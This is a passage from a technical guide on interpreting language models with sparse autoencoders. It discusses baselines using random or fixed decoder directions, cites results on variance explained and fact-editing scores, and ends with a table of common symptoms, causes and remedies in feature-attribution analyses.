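However, a vector restricted in this way is not very random. It can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction chosen by training, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed decoder vectors, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, and their fact-editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Training therefore improves the dictionary, though less than the usual scores suggest. Korznikov and colleagues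 describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and they did not test transcoders.

To test a weighted sum, it is useful to repeat the whole analysis with a retrained dictionary and again with random directions. The explanation should still hold with the retrained dictionary but not with random directions. The same comparison would make precision and recall for skip-gram rules more convincing, since a high score means little if rules built from random directions score nearly as high.

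### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The total is wrong by the same amount on every text | Missing bias, or different weight processing in training and analysis | Add the constants and use the same processing |
| The mismatch varies with the scale of the hidden states | Missing normalisation scale | Divide by the scale recorded at each source token |
| The total is right, but error supplies much of it | The dictionary misses what the layer reads | Report coverage, check the first token, try another dictionary |
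| Removing a feature works as predicted only with attention frozen | The feature also affects where heads attend | Expand the attention scores into feature pairs |
| A feature matches the concept, but removing it changes nothing | The model doesn't use it here, or other features compensate | Test related features together before naming a cause |
| Setting a feature changes the prediction, but its normal values don't vary | The feature can affect the behaviour but normally doesn't | Compare its values on matched texts |
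| Random directions have the same effect | The dictionary is uninformative for this layer | Use features from another part of the model |
| The main features disappear after retraining | An arbitrary division of the hidden state | Keep features that reappear, or use neurons for MLP layers |
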